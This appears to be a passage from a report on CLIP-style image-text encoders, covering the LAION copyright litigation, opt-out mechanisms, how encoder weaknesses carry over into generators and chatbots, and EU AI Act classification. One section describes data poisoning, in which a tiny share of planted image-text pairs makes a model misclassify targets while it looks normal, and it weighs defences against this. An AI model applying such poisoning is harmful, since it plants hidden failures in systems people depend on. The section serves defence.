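The main court case about image-text datasets began in April 2023, when the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke found many of his pictures in one of LAION's datasets and asked for their removal. According to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024), LAION replied that it had no copies, only a database of links to public images. Kneschke then sued LAION in Hamburg.

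LAION's reply was accurate about the published dataset but left out that, to make it, LAION had to download images to check whether they matched their text. In the second half of 2021 it downloaded the preview of one of Kneschke's photographs from a picture agency's website. The site's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a court press release. TechnoLlama's *LAION wins copyright infringement lawsuit in German court* notes that LAION did not dispute making a copy. The case therefore depended on whether an exception in German copyright law permitted it.

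The two exceptions that matter most cover text and data mining, which the law defines as automated analysis of digital works to obtain information such as patterns and correlations. Section 44b allows anyone, including a company, to copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the rights holder has opted out, which for online works must be done in machine-readable form. Section 60d allows research organisations with non-commercial aims to copy works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out.

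| Court | Section 44b, general mining | Section 60d, research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court, 27 September 2024 | Left open | Applies | LAION wins |
| Hamburg Higher Regional Court, 10 December 2025 | Applies | Applies | LAION wins |
| Federal Court of Justice, hearing on 3 September 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Pending |

The Regional Court based its ruling on the research exception. It suggested that section 44b would probably not have helped LAION, because a prohibition written in ordinary sentences might be machine-readable, given that language models can interpret it.

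The Higher Regional Court disagreed on that point, holding that comparing a picture with its description is itself data mining, whatever anyone later trains on the dataset. The court treated the agency's prohibition as Kneschke's own, but found that he had not shown that a machine could interpret it in 2021. It also classed building the dataset as applied research. In its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), the court explained that it did not matter that commercial firms could use the dataset, because no private company had a decisive influence over LAION.

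Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. At the hearing, the presiding judge confirmed that downloading the photograph was a reproduction, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an agency report. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining requires large amounts of data, so comparing one picture with one text does not qualify. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of data mining because it shows whether the picture and text match. LAION's argument seems stronger, because the statute's definition covers the analysis of a single work.

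German law here implements an EU directive, so the judges may first have to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) described the German court as poised to do so. The German court had not ruled by 5 December 2026. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the decision date, though the decision could be a judgment or a referral. Another case before the EU court, about Google's chatbot, may not settle the matter, because the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) considered its questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible.

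A final ruling based only on section 60d would protect non-profits and universities, while one based on section 44b would also help companies that respect valid opt-outs. Neither ruling would settle the legal position of a company that trains on LAION's dataset, because the company makes its own copies when it downloads the pictures and needs its own legal basis for doing so.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in the UK. Part of the case failed because the acts in question took place abroad (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). The court also did not accept that the trained model was itself a copy of the pictures.

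### Opting out

People who appear in web pictures, and those who own them, rarely consent to the use of these pictures for training. They mostly have to opt out, and each opt-out method affects only part of the process.

Hugging Face, the platform that hosts CommonPool, offers a tool for finding and removing one's own data. Hong and colleagues point out that people must know they are in the dataset and do the searching themselves. LAION's curators recommended their own search tool, but strangers could also use it to find pictures of other people. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, a member of LAION replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since LAION did not host them. Removing the images from the website would prevent new downloads but would not delete existing copies.

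Website owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away. Common Crawl follows these files, but the snapshots behind CommonPool end in 2022, before many sites added restrictions on AI. The program that downloads CommonPool's images follows instructions attached to individual images but does not check the current robots.txt. Someone who downloads CommonPool today can therefore still get images from a site that blocked AI crawlers in 2024.

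In Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), Paul Keller reads the Hamburg appeal ruling as requiring that an automated process be able to find, interpret and act on an opt-out for it to count legally. The court judged this by the technology of 2021. Keller doubts that it would reach the same result for a download made in 2025, when language models could interpret a site's terms. A developer who collects pictures now therefore cannot safely rely on LAION's victory to ignore a prohibition written in plain language.

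Technical standards would reduce the uncertainty, but in December 2025 several were competing. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force had drafted only two terms for expressing preferences and had not agreed on either. Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, had launched its own signals, including "ai-train" for training and "ai-input" for giving content to a model. A group of publishers supported a more detailed system called RSL, and other protocols already existed. These categories do not always fit how people build datasets. LAION ran Kneschke's photograph through an already trained model, so a site that prohibited only "ai-train" might not have prohibited the download. RSL also has a category for all automated processing, which would probably have covered the download.

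### Planted image-text pairs

Anyone can put a picture online with misleading text, and a crawler may collect both. Doing this to influence a model is called data poisoning. In experiments, researchers have made contrastive models misclassify particular images by altering far less than 1% of the training pairs, while the models' scores on ordinary tests stayed normal.

The small share is less surprising given how unevenly the web covers subjects. A few dozen pairs out of 400 million can supply much of what a model learns about a rare concept. An auditor who inspects a random sample will probably miss so few pairs.

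When a corpus is published as links, an address may lead to a different picture from the one the curators saw. As an integrity check, a developer can compute the hash of each downloaded file and discard the pair if the hash differs from the published one. This also discards pairs whose pictures have changed harmlessly, such as when a website has compressed them again, which shrinks the corpus. The check does not protect against pairs that someone altered before the curators computed the hashes.

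Filtering can catch some of this material. A similarity threshold removes pairs whose text clearly does not fit the image, and limiting the number of pairs from each website reduces the influence of any one source. However, a filter model can share the weaknesses of the model it is meant to protect. Adding a second filter helps if its training data really is different.

Robust training methods are meant to reduce the influence of any single pair. Developers can vary each picture and text during training so that the model is less likely to rely on an odd detail, or fine-tune the finished model on a smaller set of trusted pairs. The sigmoid loss is robust to corrupted pairs, but this is only limited evidence that it would resist tampering aimed at a particular result. All of these methods can also reduce accuracy on rare but genuine pairs.

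A city that downloads a pretrained encoder to sort its street photographs can use few of these defences. It can get the weights from the original publisher and compare the file's hash with the published one. It can also test the classes where an error would matter most, although a good result on ordinary pictures does not rule out tampering.

### Open and closed corpora

Almost everything these audits found is known because LAION and the DataComp team published their data. Private corpora come from the same public web, so they probably contained similar material before filtering, and outsiders cannot check how much of it the filters removed. A lack of reported problems therefore does not show that a closed corpus is cleaner. Hong and colleagues argue that correcting one widely used dataset can be more effective than dealing with each model trained on it, but they acknowledge that such audits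 may encourage developers to be more secretive.

Publishing a dataset also causes harm, however. People have downloaded DataComp's datasets, including the smaller subsets, more than 2.2 million times. Each person who fetches the images makes new copies of whatever the links lead to, and later corrections to the dataset do not delete those copies. CommonPool's curators intended it for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use. LAION's curators also advised against using LAION-5B in deployed systems without careful investigation, and companies used it to build products with millions of users.

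The evidence supports opening corpora to auditors, but not releasing them to everyone before anyone has screened them. A developer could let child-protection organisations check the data against their lists of known abuse images, give vetted researchers access to a random sample, and publish the filtering rules and the results. This would allow most of the auditing that full release allows, while spreading fewer copies of private or illegal pictures. It would help independent researchers who want to train their own models less, because they need the data itself.

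Screening billions of links is feasible, as LAION showed by releasing a cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, eight months after withdrawing the original. Anyone who still has the original tables, or pictures downloaded from them, should delete them and use Re-LAION-5B instead.

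## Tracing what other AI systems inherit from the encoder

Developers often build one half of a dual encoder into another system. A city that never installs CLIP may still depend on it through an image generator or a chatbot, and that system may also miss details that the encoder leaves out.

### Where the encoders end up

The image generator Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder. It starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. A network predicts the noise to remove, usually once with the user's prompt and once with an empty text, and the program exaggerates the difference:

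prediction = ε(empty) + *w* (ε(prompt) − ε(empty))

where ε is the predicted noise and *w* is a number above 1 that makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. The prompt reaches the network only as the text encoder's output, a list of numbers for each token. If two prompts had exactly the same output, the generator would draw the same picture for both from the same starting noise. The encoder's limit of 77 tokens also carries over. Lavoie and colleagues put this at three or four sentences, so a generator that passes on only one block of text ignores the rest of a longer prompt.

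Some chatbots use CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA-1.5, an open chatbot, divides a picture into 576 patches and runs the encoder on them. A small two-layer network converts the output for each patch into a vector that the language model can process like a word. The language model receives these vectors together with the user's question. Training LLaVA-1.5 doesn't change CLIP's weights.

Most open-source chatbots used CLIP in early 2024, according to *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024). The range of encoders in use has since widened. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) lists CLIP in the LLaVA models, SigLIP in Idefics3 and Alibaba's own encoders in the Qwen models. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes SigLIP 2 as commonly used.

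A complete dual encoder can also rank generated images. A program generates, say, 20 pictures for one prompt, computes the cosine similarity of each with the prompt, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the encoder barely distinguishes who is eating whom, a picture with the roles reversed will score almost as high as a correct one. VQAScore instead asks a chatbot whether the picture shows the text and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, but that chatbot may also contain a CLIP encoder.

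Training data is the least visible way for other systems to inherit from CLIP. LAION kept only image-text pairs whose CLIP embeddings were similar enough, so a model trained on LAION can reflect CLIP's biases even if it uses none of CLIP's weights.

### Prompts that CLIP confuses

In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) searched for sentences that CLIP's text encoder confuses. They compared every pair of sentences in a collection. Among the pairs that a separate language encoder rated as clearly different, they kept the 150 with the most similar CLIP embeddings. One pair was "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". GPT-4 then described the patterns it found in these pairs and wrote new examples of each.

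This produced 14 kinds of failure, including negation, numbers, spatial relations and differences in time. The researchers gave the new pairs to three versions of Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney, and checked the pictures by hand. The systems made errors on 80.0% of these pairs, compared with 20.5% of pairs from a baseline method.

The manual check was necessary because prompts with similar embeddings do not guarantee similar pictures. CLIP's embedding summarises the whole sentence, but Stable Diffusion receives an output for every token, which may preserve some of the differences between prompts. The result is strong evidence that CLIP's confusions predict a generator's errors, but weaker evidence that CLIP causes them all, since a generator can also draw the wrong number of cups even when its encoder represents the prompt well.

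### Images that CLIP confuses

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and another team applied the same idea to images. They searched ImageNet and a LAION collection for pairs of pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They looked for the visible difference in each pair and wrote a question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. Their benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A chatbot scores on a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing gives 25%.

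OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 38.7% and LLaVA-1.5 24.7%. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, so they got at least 91.4% of the pairs right. All these chatbots date from 2023, and newer ones are much better at visual tasks. On *Blind-Spots-Bench*, a visual test from 2026, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5 by 13 to 19 percentage points in each of three groups of tasks.

To test whether the chatbots' errors came from the encoder, the team sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint. They then correlated CLIP's accuracy across the patterns with each chatbot's. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both contain CLIP-type encoders, had correlations of 0.87 and 0.71, respectively. The correlation for GPT-4 was 0.31.

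These numbers are imprecise because they are based on only nine patterns. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.97 for LLaVA-1.5 and from about −0.45 to 0.8 for GPT-4, so they overlap. Google's Bard and Gemini reached 0.79 and 0.72, although Google had not said that they contained CLIP. Some patterns may be hard for every model.

Changing the encoder gives more direct evidence. When the team alternated CLIP's patch outputs with DINOv2's in the original LLaVA, the model's MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 16.7%, and it followed instructions as well as before. In LLaVA-1.5, the score rose from 24.7% to 31.3% with twice as many patch vectors. But when both models used only CLIP at the same image resolution, LLaVA-1.5 scored about four times as high as the original LLaVA (24.7% versus 6.0%), so much of the original's weakness came from something other than the encoder.

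### Missing or unused information

In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) dispute that the encoder loses the necessary detail. They compared CLIP with chatbots that use the same frozen image encoder. The table gives the share of pairs on which both answers were right.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 25% | 14.0% | 36.0% |
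| Object left or right of another | 25% | 1.9% | 93.2% |
| Object on or under another | 25% | 23.3% | 52.4% |

The MMVP figure for LLaVA-1.5 differs from the earlier 24.7% because Li and colleagues used a smaller version and a different scoring method. The left-right result is the clearest. CLIP's encoder must capture which object is on the left, because LLaVA-1.5 has no other source for the answer.

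LLaVA-1.5 gets more out of the encoder partly because it uses the output for every patch, not just CLIP's single summary embedding. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on only the summary, it got 8.7% of the left-right pairs right, compared with 68.9% for one trained the same way on all the patches. But patch outputs alone are not enough, since adding them to CLIP raised its left-right score only from 1.9% to 9.7%, or to 22.3% with information about each patch's position. Li and colleagues also credit the user's question, which helps the chatbot give more weight to the relevant patches. The importance of patch outputs also points to a weakness in how MMVP's pairs were chosen, because two pictures can have almost the same summary embedding but different patch outputs.

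Other researchers have looked for the fault in the language model. Chatbots often fail at simple geometric tasks, such as counting the points where two lines cross, but *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that linear probes on the encoders of two small chatbots solved these tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that chatbots dropped to near chance at judging depth and matching points between pictures, even where a direct readout of their encoder did well. The project's web page adds that fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the network that connects the two.

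Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each fault occurs in *Encoded but Unused*. They asked two chatbots about the colour, material or shape of objects in pictures, and trained a probe to detect the right answer in each chatbot's internal representation of the picture. When LLaVA-1.6 answered wrongly, the probe detected the right answer 84.4% of the time. For Qwen2.5-VL, it did so 70.0% of the time.

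A probe can also report evidence that isn't there, so the researchers calculated a lower bound. Let *m* be the share of errors in which the probe finds nothing, and *m*′ the same share after they add noise to the object. They assume that, where the information really is missing, the probe finds nothing at least as often as it does in the noisy pictures. Errors with missing information can then make up at most *m*/*m*′ of the total, and the share with unused information is at least

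1 − *m*/*m*′

This gives at least 77.5% for LLaVA-1.6 and 61.0% for Qwen2.5-VL. Increasing the language model's attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the answer and 12% of the other errors.

Captions often mention colour, material and shape, so training on captions encourages an encoder to preserve them. A larger share of the information could be missing about a dog's direction or the number of windows. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) suggest that some errors come from a mismatch between visual and linguistic representations, rather than from the encoder or the language model alone, and that larger models will not remove this mismatch.

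The language model can also make up for a weak encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) disrupted how three CLIP-based chatbots combined information across the picture, and the language models recovered much of the lost performance. A known weakness in CLIP is therefore a good reason to test a chatbot for the same weakness, but the chatbot may not share it.

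### Shared components and shared errors

If many organisations build on one encoder, a picture that it represents badly may defeat all their systems at once. Suppose that two systems are each wrong on a share *p* of cases and that their errors have a correlation φ. The share on which both are wrong is

*p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10%, the chance that both systems err is 1% if the errors are independent, 5.5% if φ is 0.5 and 10% if the errors coincide. Someone whom one system misjudges would normally have a good chance with the next, but correlated errors reduce that chance. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the formal argument to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation and still leave society worse off than separate, noisier judgements would.

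*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people more often. Results for systems built on the same foundation model were mixed and depended heavily on how developers had adapted the model.

In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the encoder's effect more directly, on five tasks outlining organs, tumours or other structures in medical images. They froze 11 public encoders, including two versions of CLIP, trained four small output layers on each, and scored each resulting system on every test image. Scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.96 on average when two systems used the same encoder or closely related ones, and at 0.23 to 0.68 otherwise. In a larger pool of 17 encoders, the correlations between different members of one family, such as two sizes of CLIP, fell in between.

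They also calculated how many independent systems a group is worth. For *M* systems whose failures have an average correlation ρ, the effective number is

*M*/(1 + (*M* − 1)ρ)

so four systems with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 4/2.5 = 1.6. Groups of four with four different encoders were worth only 1.56 to 2.92 on average, where a failure meant a score in roughly the lowest third. Switching to another encoder reduces shared errors but leaves many of them, perhaps because some images are hard for every model.

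The systems that shared an encoder differed only in a tiny output layer, so commercial products built on one encoder probably have less similar errors than these systems did. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders or used richer output layers, the gap between systems with the same encoder and systems with different encoders narrowed, partly because those with different encoders sometimes became more alike.

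### Whether chatbots still need a pretrained encoder

Some developers have stopped using pretrained encoders. Moonshot AI trained the encoder of Kimi K3 from scratch together with its language model. Google's Gemma 4 and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling have no separate encoder and feed image patches almost directly to the language model. The later Inkling 2 Small has an encoder again, with 292 million parameters.

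These models differ in too many ways to show which design is best, so Brown and colleagues at Meta and New York University trained their own from scratch on common data. They gave every design the same total computation, including any used to pretrain the encoder. An encoder trained jointly with the language model did as well as one pretrained with MetaCLIP's contrastive method or with three other methods. The result was the same when they left pretraining out of the total. More pretraining raised the encoder's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the finished model answered questions about images no better.

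Removing the encoder did hurt. The table shows results for a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each added part has about 400 million.

| Design | All image questions | Charts and written text |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained from scratch | 44.4% | 38.2% |
| No encoder | 39.0% | 25.2% |
| No encoder, wider language model | 38.6% | 29.3% |
| Image-only parts in the first eight layers | 45.0% | 36.0% |
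| Image-only parts in the last eight layers | 35.1% | 23.3% |

Widening the language model added as many parameters as the encoder has, but these were also used for text, and the overall score did not improve. When Brown and colleagues reserved the same number of parameters for images and put them in the earliest layers, the model performed as well as one with an encoder. Across language models of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, the design without an encoder needed about three times as much computation to match the design with one.

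SigLIP 2 could still be useful to a chatbot developer despite the study's results. The study's pretrained encoders learned from the same images as the rest of the model, whereas SigLIP 2 brings what it learned from 40 billion training examples of Google's data. The study's models were also small, and most of their training used pictures only 224 pixels wide. The results apply only to models that answer in words, not to zero-shot classification or image search.

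I expect new chatbots to depend less on a few pretrained encoders, though products already in use will keep theirs for years. Shared errors may still persist through training data. Brown and colleagues trained all their models on captions written by Qwen2.5-VL, so the captions omit details that Qwen2.5-VL misses. As encoders become private components of larger models, published tests of CLIP and SigLIP will be less informative about any particular product.

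### Finding the encoder in a product

A developer tracing the encoder in an open-weight model can first check the configuration file, which often names the "vision tower" or "text encoder". The technical report may say whether training changed the encoder. If neither source has this information, the developer can compare the model's weights with those of public encoders. Identical weights indicate a frozen copy, and very similar ones suggest a fine-tuned copy.

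The buyer of a closed product has to ask the supplier about the encoder, and the supplier may have a legal duty to pass on some of this information. Useful questions are which encoder and version the product contains, whether the supplier fine-tuned it, and whether customers will be told before it changes. The product's behaviour gives only weak clues. If an image generator always ignores an object named at the end of a very long prompt, CLIP's 77-token limit could be the cause, but other encoders have limits too.

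What to retest depends on the product's use, whether or not the supplier answers.

| Use | Possible inheritance | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing from a prompt | Text encoder | Swapped roles, negation, numbers, details late in the prompt |
| Answering questions about images | Image encoder | Direction, position, counts, viewpoint, written text |
| Ranking images | Both encoders | Whether a correct image beats one with roles or numbers swapped |
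| Any of these, after training on filtered pairs | The filter's preferences | Rare classes and local names |

A developer can also repeat MMVP's method on their own pictures by finding pairs to which the suspected encoder gives nearly identical embeddings and a self-supervised encoder gives different ones, then asking the product about the difference. MMVP's thresholds, similarity above 0.95 for CLIP and below 0.6 for DINOv2, suit those two encoders, and others need their own.

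If the city sorts its street photographs with SigLIP 2 and checks the results with a chatbot that also contains SigLIP 2, the chatbot may repeat many of the classifier's errors. The city can measure this on 500 labelled pictures. If the classifier is wrong on 100 of them and the chatbot on 50, independent errors would overlap on about 10 pictures. An overlap of 40 would mean that the chatbot is right on only 60 of the classifier's 100 errors, instead of about 90. The city should then try a chatbot with a different encoder and measure the overlap again, since a different encoder does not guarantee different errors.

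## Deciding which laws and duties apply

Some legal duties depend on the type of model. In particular, the EU's AI Act sets specific duties for general-purpose AI models, so it matters whether a contrastive model counts as one. Other duties depend on how someone uses the model, whatever its type.

### Definitions proposed before the AI Act

In May 2022, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) listed CLIP and Wu Dao 2.0 among the most influential general-purpose AI systems. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from technology, proposed a definition based on whether a system has multiple purposes. A system that finds skin cancer in images has one intended purpose, and a system that can also find potholes has two. By that count, CLIP has as many purposes as its users can think of classes.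 The definition's weakness is that "multiple" could mean as few as two, which would cover some fairly simple products.

The EU governments' draft of late 2022 was at least as broad. In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) warned that the draft might cover linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They cite a survey in which 45% of European start-ups thought their systems were general-purpose under the draft, and another 13% were unsure.

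Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues (2022) suggested a narrower test in *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems*. A system is general-purpose if it can do, or learn to do, a range of distinct tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. CLIP seems to pass, because OpenAI trained it only to match images with texts, and it can also read signs, recognise actions and guess where a photograph was taken. But these could all be described as one task, choosing the text that best fits a picture, which would make CLIP a classifier that is useful in many fields. The definition leaves open whether CLIP qualifies because it gives no way to tell one task from another.

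Uuk and colleagues tried to fill that gap with four approaches. They proposed that a system should count as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any one of them.

| Approach | What it measures | Result for CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Number of distinct tasks | Depends on how the list divides up image classification |
| Performance | How well the system does them | Mixed: 93.5% on pet breeds, 24.8% on counting |
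| Adaptability | How easily it takes on new tasks | Clear pass |
| Emergence | Abilities that appear only at larger scale | Little evidence |

The quantity approach needs an official list of tasks, and the candidates differ greatly in size and scope. O*NET, a database of occupations, has 19,500 task statements, while BIG-bench has 213 tasks and covers only language. Under one proposal, which set the threshold at ten tasks, CLIP would pass easily if the list had separate entries for identifying plants and reading road signs, but would probably fail if it had a single entry for image classification.

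CLIP is general-purpose under the scheme of Uuk and colleagues, and the adaptability approach suits it best. Their example of a new task that a general-purpose system could learn is classifying new kinds of objects, and they treat good zero-shot performance as a practical sign of generality. Emergence adds little to the case, since CLIP's average error fell smoothly with more computation, but they would not exclude a system for lacking it.

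### The definition in the AI Act

The final Act attaches these duties to models rather than systems. Article 3(63), quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release.

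Two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law, give mixed guidance on dual encoders. Under recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters that are trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale should count as general. CLIP's largest Vision Transformer version has 428 million parameters and Florence's dual encoder has 893 million, so both are below that threshold, but Clipstral has 1.24 billion and the largest Perception Encoder has 2.42 billion. Recital 99 describes large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model because they produce flexible content that suits many tasks. Dual encoders don't produce content, but a typical example doesn't exclude other kinds of model.

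The Commission turned this into a test that companies can check. A model should count as general-purpose if it meets both of these conditions:

- its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs on decimal numbers;
- it can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, shows that the consultation draft set the threshold at 10²². The Commission explains that it raised the threshold because the models used to justify the lower one came from non-commercial researchers.

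Meeting the test is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations meets both conditions but falls outside the category if it can do nothing else. A model that fails the test can "exceptionally" qualify if it is general enough. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that "significant generality" remains undefined.

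### Counting the operations

To estimate training compute from hardware, the Commission multiplies four numbers:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

where *N* is the number of processors, *L* the training time in seconds, *H* the top speed of one processor in operations per second, and *U* the share of that speed that training actually achieved.

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP's largest Vision Transformer, ViT-L/14, for 12 days on 256 V100 processors, each capable of at most about 125 trillion operations per second. Twelve days are 1,036,800 seconds, so at full speed

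*C* = 256 × 1,036,800 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.3 × 10²²

The table repeats the calculation for CLIP's largest ResNet version, RN50x64, and for Florence, whose A100 processors have a top speed of about 312 trillion operations per second.

| Model | Processors and days | Full speed | 50% utilisation | 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 256 V100, 12 days | 3.3 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²² |
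| CLIP, RN50x64 | 592 V100, 18 days | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5.8 × 10²² | 3.5 × 10²² |
| Florence | 512 A100, 10 days | 1.4 × 10²³ | 6.9 × 10²² | 4.1 × 10²² |

At 100% utilisation, which no real training run achieves, two of the three models would exceed the 10²³ threshold. RN50x64 would have needed 87% utilisation to reach it and Florence 72%. At the 50% the Commission assumed in its own worked example, all three models are below the threshold, though they would all have exceeded the draft's lower one.

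The guidelines also allow an estimate from the model's design. For large language models, the Commission multiplies 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. If each image patch counts as a token, CLIP's image encoder, with about 300 million parameters, 12.8 billion training images and 256 patches per image, used

6 × (3 × 10⁸) × (1.28 × 10¹⁰) × 256 ≈ 5.9 × 10²¹

This is lower than the hardware estimate, partly because it leaves out the text encoder and the time processors spend waiting for data. The Commission accepts any method the provider believes is accurate to within 30% and expects providers to document their assumptions.

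Newer image encoders can exceed the compute threshold. By the same formula, training an encoder with 2 billion parameters on 40 billion images of 256 patches each would take about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. Such a model meets the compute condition, so its classification depends on what it can generate.

### An encoder on its own

A dual encoder only selects among texts the user supplied, so it doesn't generate language in any ordinary sense and fails the second condition, however much computation its training took. The result could change if a developer released more than the two encoders. For example, SigLIP 2's training includes captioning, and a released model that could still write captions would generate text.

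The Commission chose language as a criterion because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It also includes image and video generators because their output suits many tasks, although they usually have a narrower range of uses. Supporters of the Future of Life Institute's position could reply that zero-shot classification also suits many tasks, and cite recital 98 for any encoder with more than a billion parameters. That argument is reasonable, but it has to rely on the word "exceptionally", and dual encoders are a large and ordinary class of models. A dual encoder on its own is therefore probably not a general-purpose AI model under the Commission's reading. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

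The practical stakes are smaller than they look for openly licensed encoders. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what providers of general-purpose models must do:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give developers who build on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if they are based elsewhere.

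Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and the last, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk only above 10²⁵ operations, about 70 times Florence's full-speed figure. For an encoder like Clipstral, the classification would mainly decide whether Mistral must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The summary would still help anyone auditing a private corpus.

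These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain a model if that would be impossible or a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify what they leave undone.

### An encoder inside a larger model

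A chatbot or image generator that contains an encoder can generate text or images, so it meets the second condition. When a developer builds existing weights, such as an encoder's, into a new model, the European Commission wants the compute used to train them included in the new model's cumulative figure, which it applies to the threshold for systemic risk. For the 10²³ threshold, it counts all compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters, which on a natural reading includes the compute used to train the encoder.

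The encoder usually makes little difference. One unnamed language model in the guidelines has 1.7 billion parameters and took 3.7 × 10²³ operations to train. Adding CLIP's ViT-L/14 would increase that by about 3%, assuming 30% utilisation. But the encoder can determine whether a model near the threshold crosses it. Another unnamed language model in the guidelines took 7.5 × 10²² operations, which is below the threshold. If a developer joined it to an encoder that took as much computation as Florence, the combined model would reach about 1.2 × 10²³ and meet both conditions.

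CLIP's training compute probably does not count toward a later model's total if that model does not contain CLIP's weights. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent model in distillation and auxiliary models such as those that score outputs during training. A model that only used CLIP to filter its image-text pairs seems closer to these cases than to a model that contains CLIP's weights.

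The company that places the combined model on the market under its own name is its provider and carries the duties. If a developer uploads a model to a public repository as part of a commercial activity, that counts as placing it on the market, and the developer is the provider, not the repository's host. A company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If a city fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model for a week on eight A100 processors at half their peak speed, it would use about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/170 of the threshold for becoming a provider.

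### Duties that depend on the use

For most users of an encoder, the rules on uses matter more. They apply to any AI system, general-purpose or not, and the classes a user types in can determine which rules are relevant. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices and the main high-risk uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the high-risk duties and adding the newest bans. The table applies these rules to products that might contain a dual encoder.

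| Use | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting faces indiscriminately from the web or security cameras to build a face-recognition database | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
| Labelling employees or pupils "angry" or "bored" | Banned, with narrow exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Deducing certain protected characteristics, such as religion, from faces | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
| Live identification of people in public places for the police | Banned, with narrow exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
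| Generating intimate pictures of a real person without consent | Banned | 2 December 2026 |
| Remote identification, emotion recognition or biometric categorisation outside the bans | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of certain regulated products | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |

The new ban on intimate pictures covers an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder, but not a dual encoder by itself, because a dual encoder cannot generate anything. A provider violates the ban by selling a system intended to produce such pictures, or by selling, without reasonable safeguards, a system that foreseeably produces them.

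The "shoplifter" class for shop cameras is a harder case. The Act also bans some systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime. Whether the ban covers a label on a still picture depends on how the shop uses the label. A shop that uses it to decide which customers to follow comes much closer to the banned practice than one that only counts people entering.

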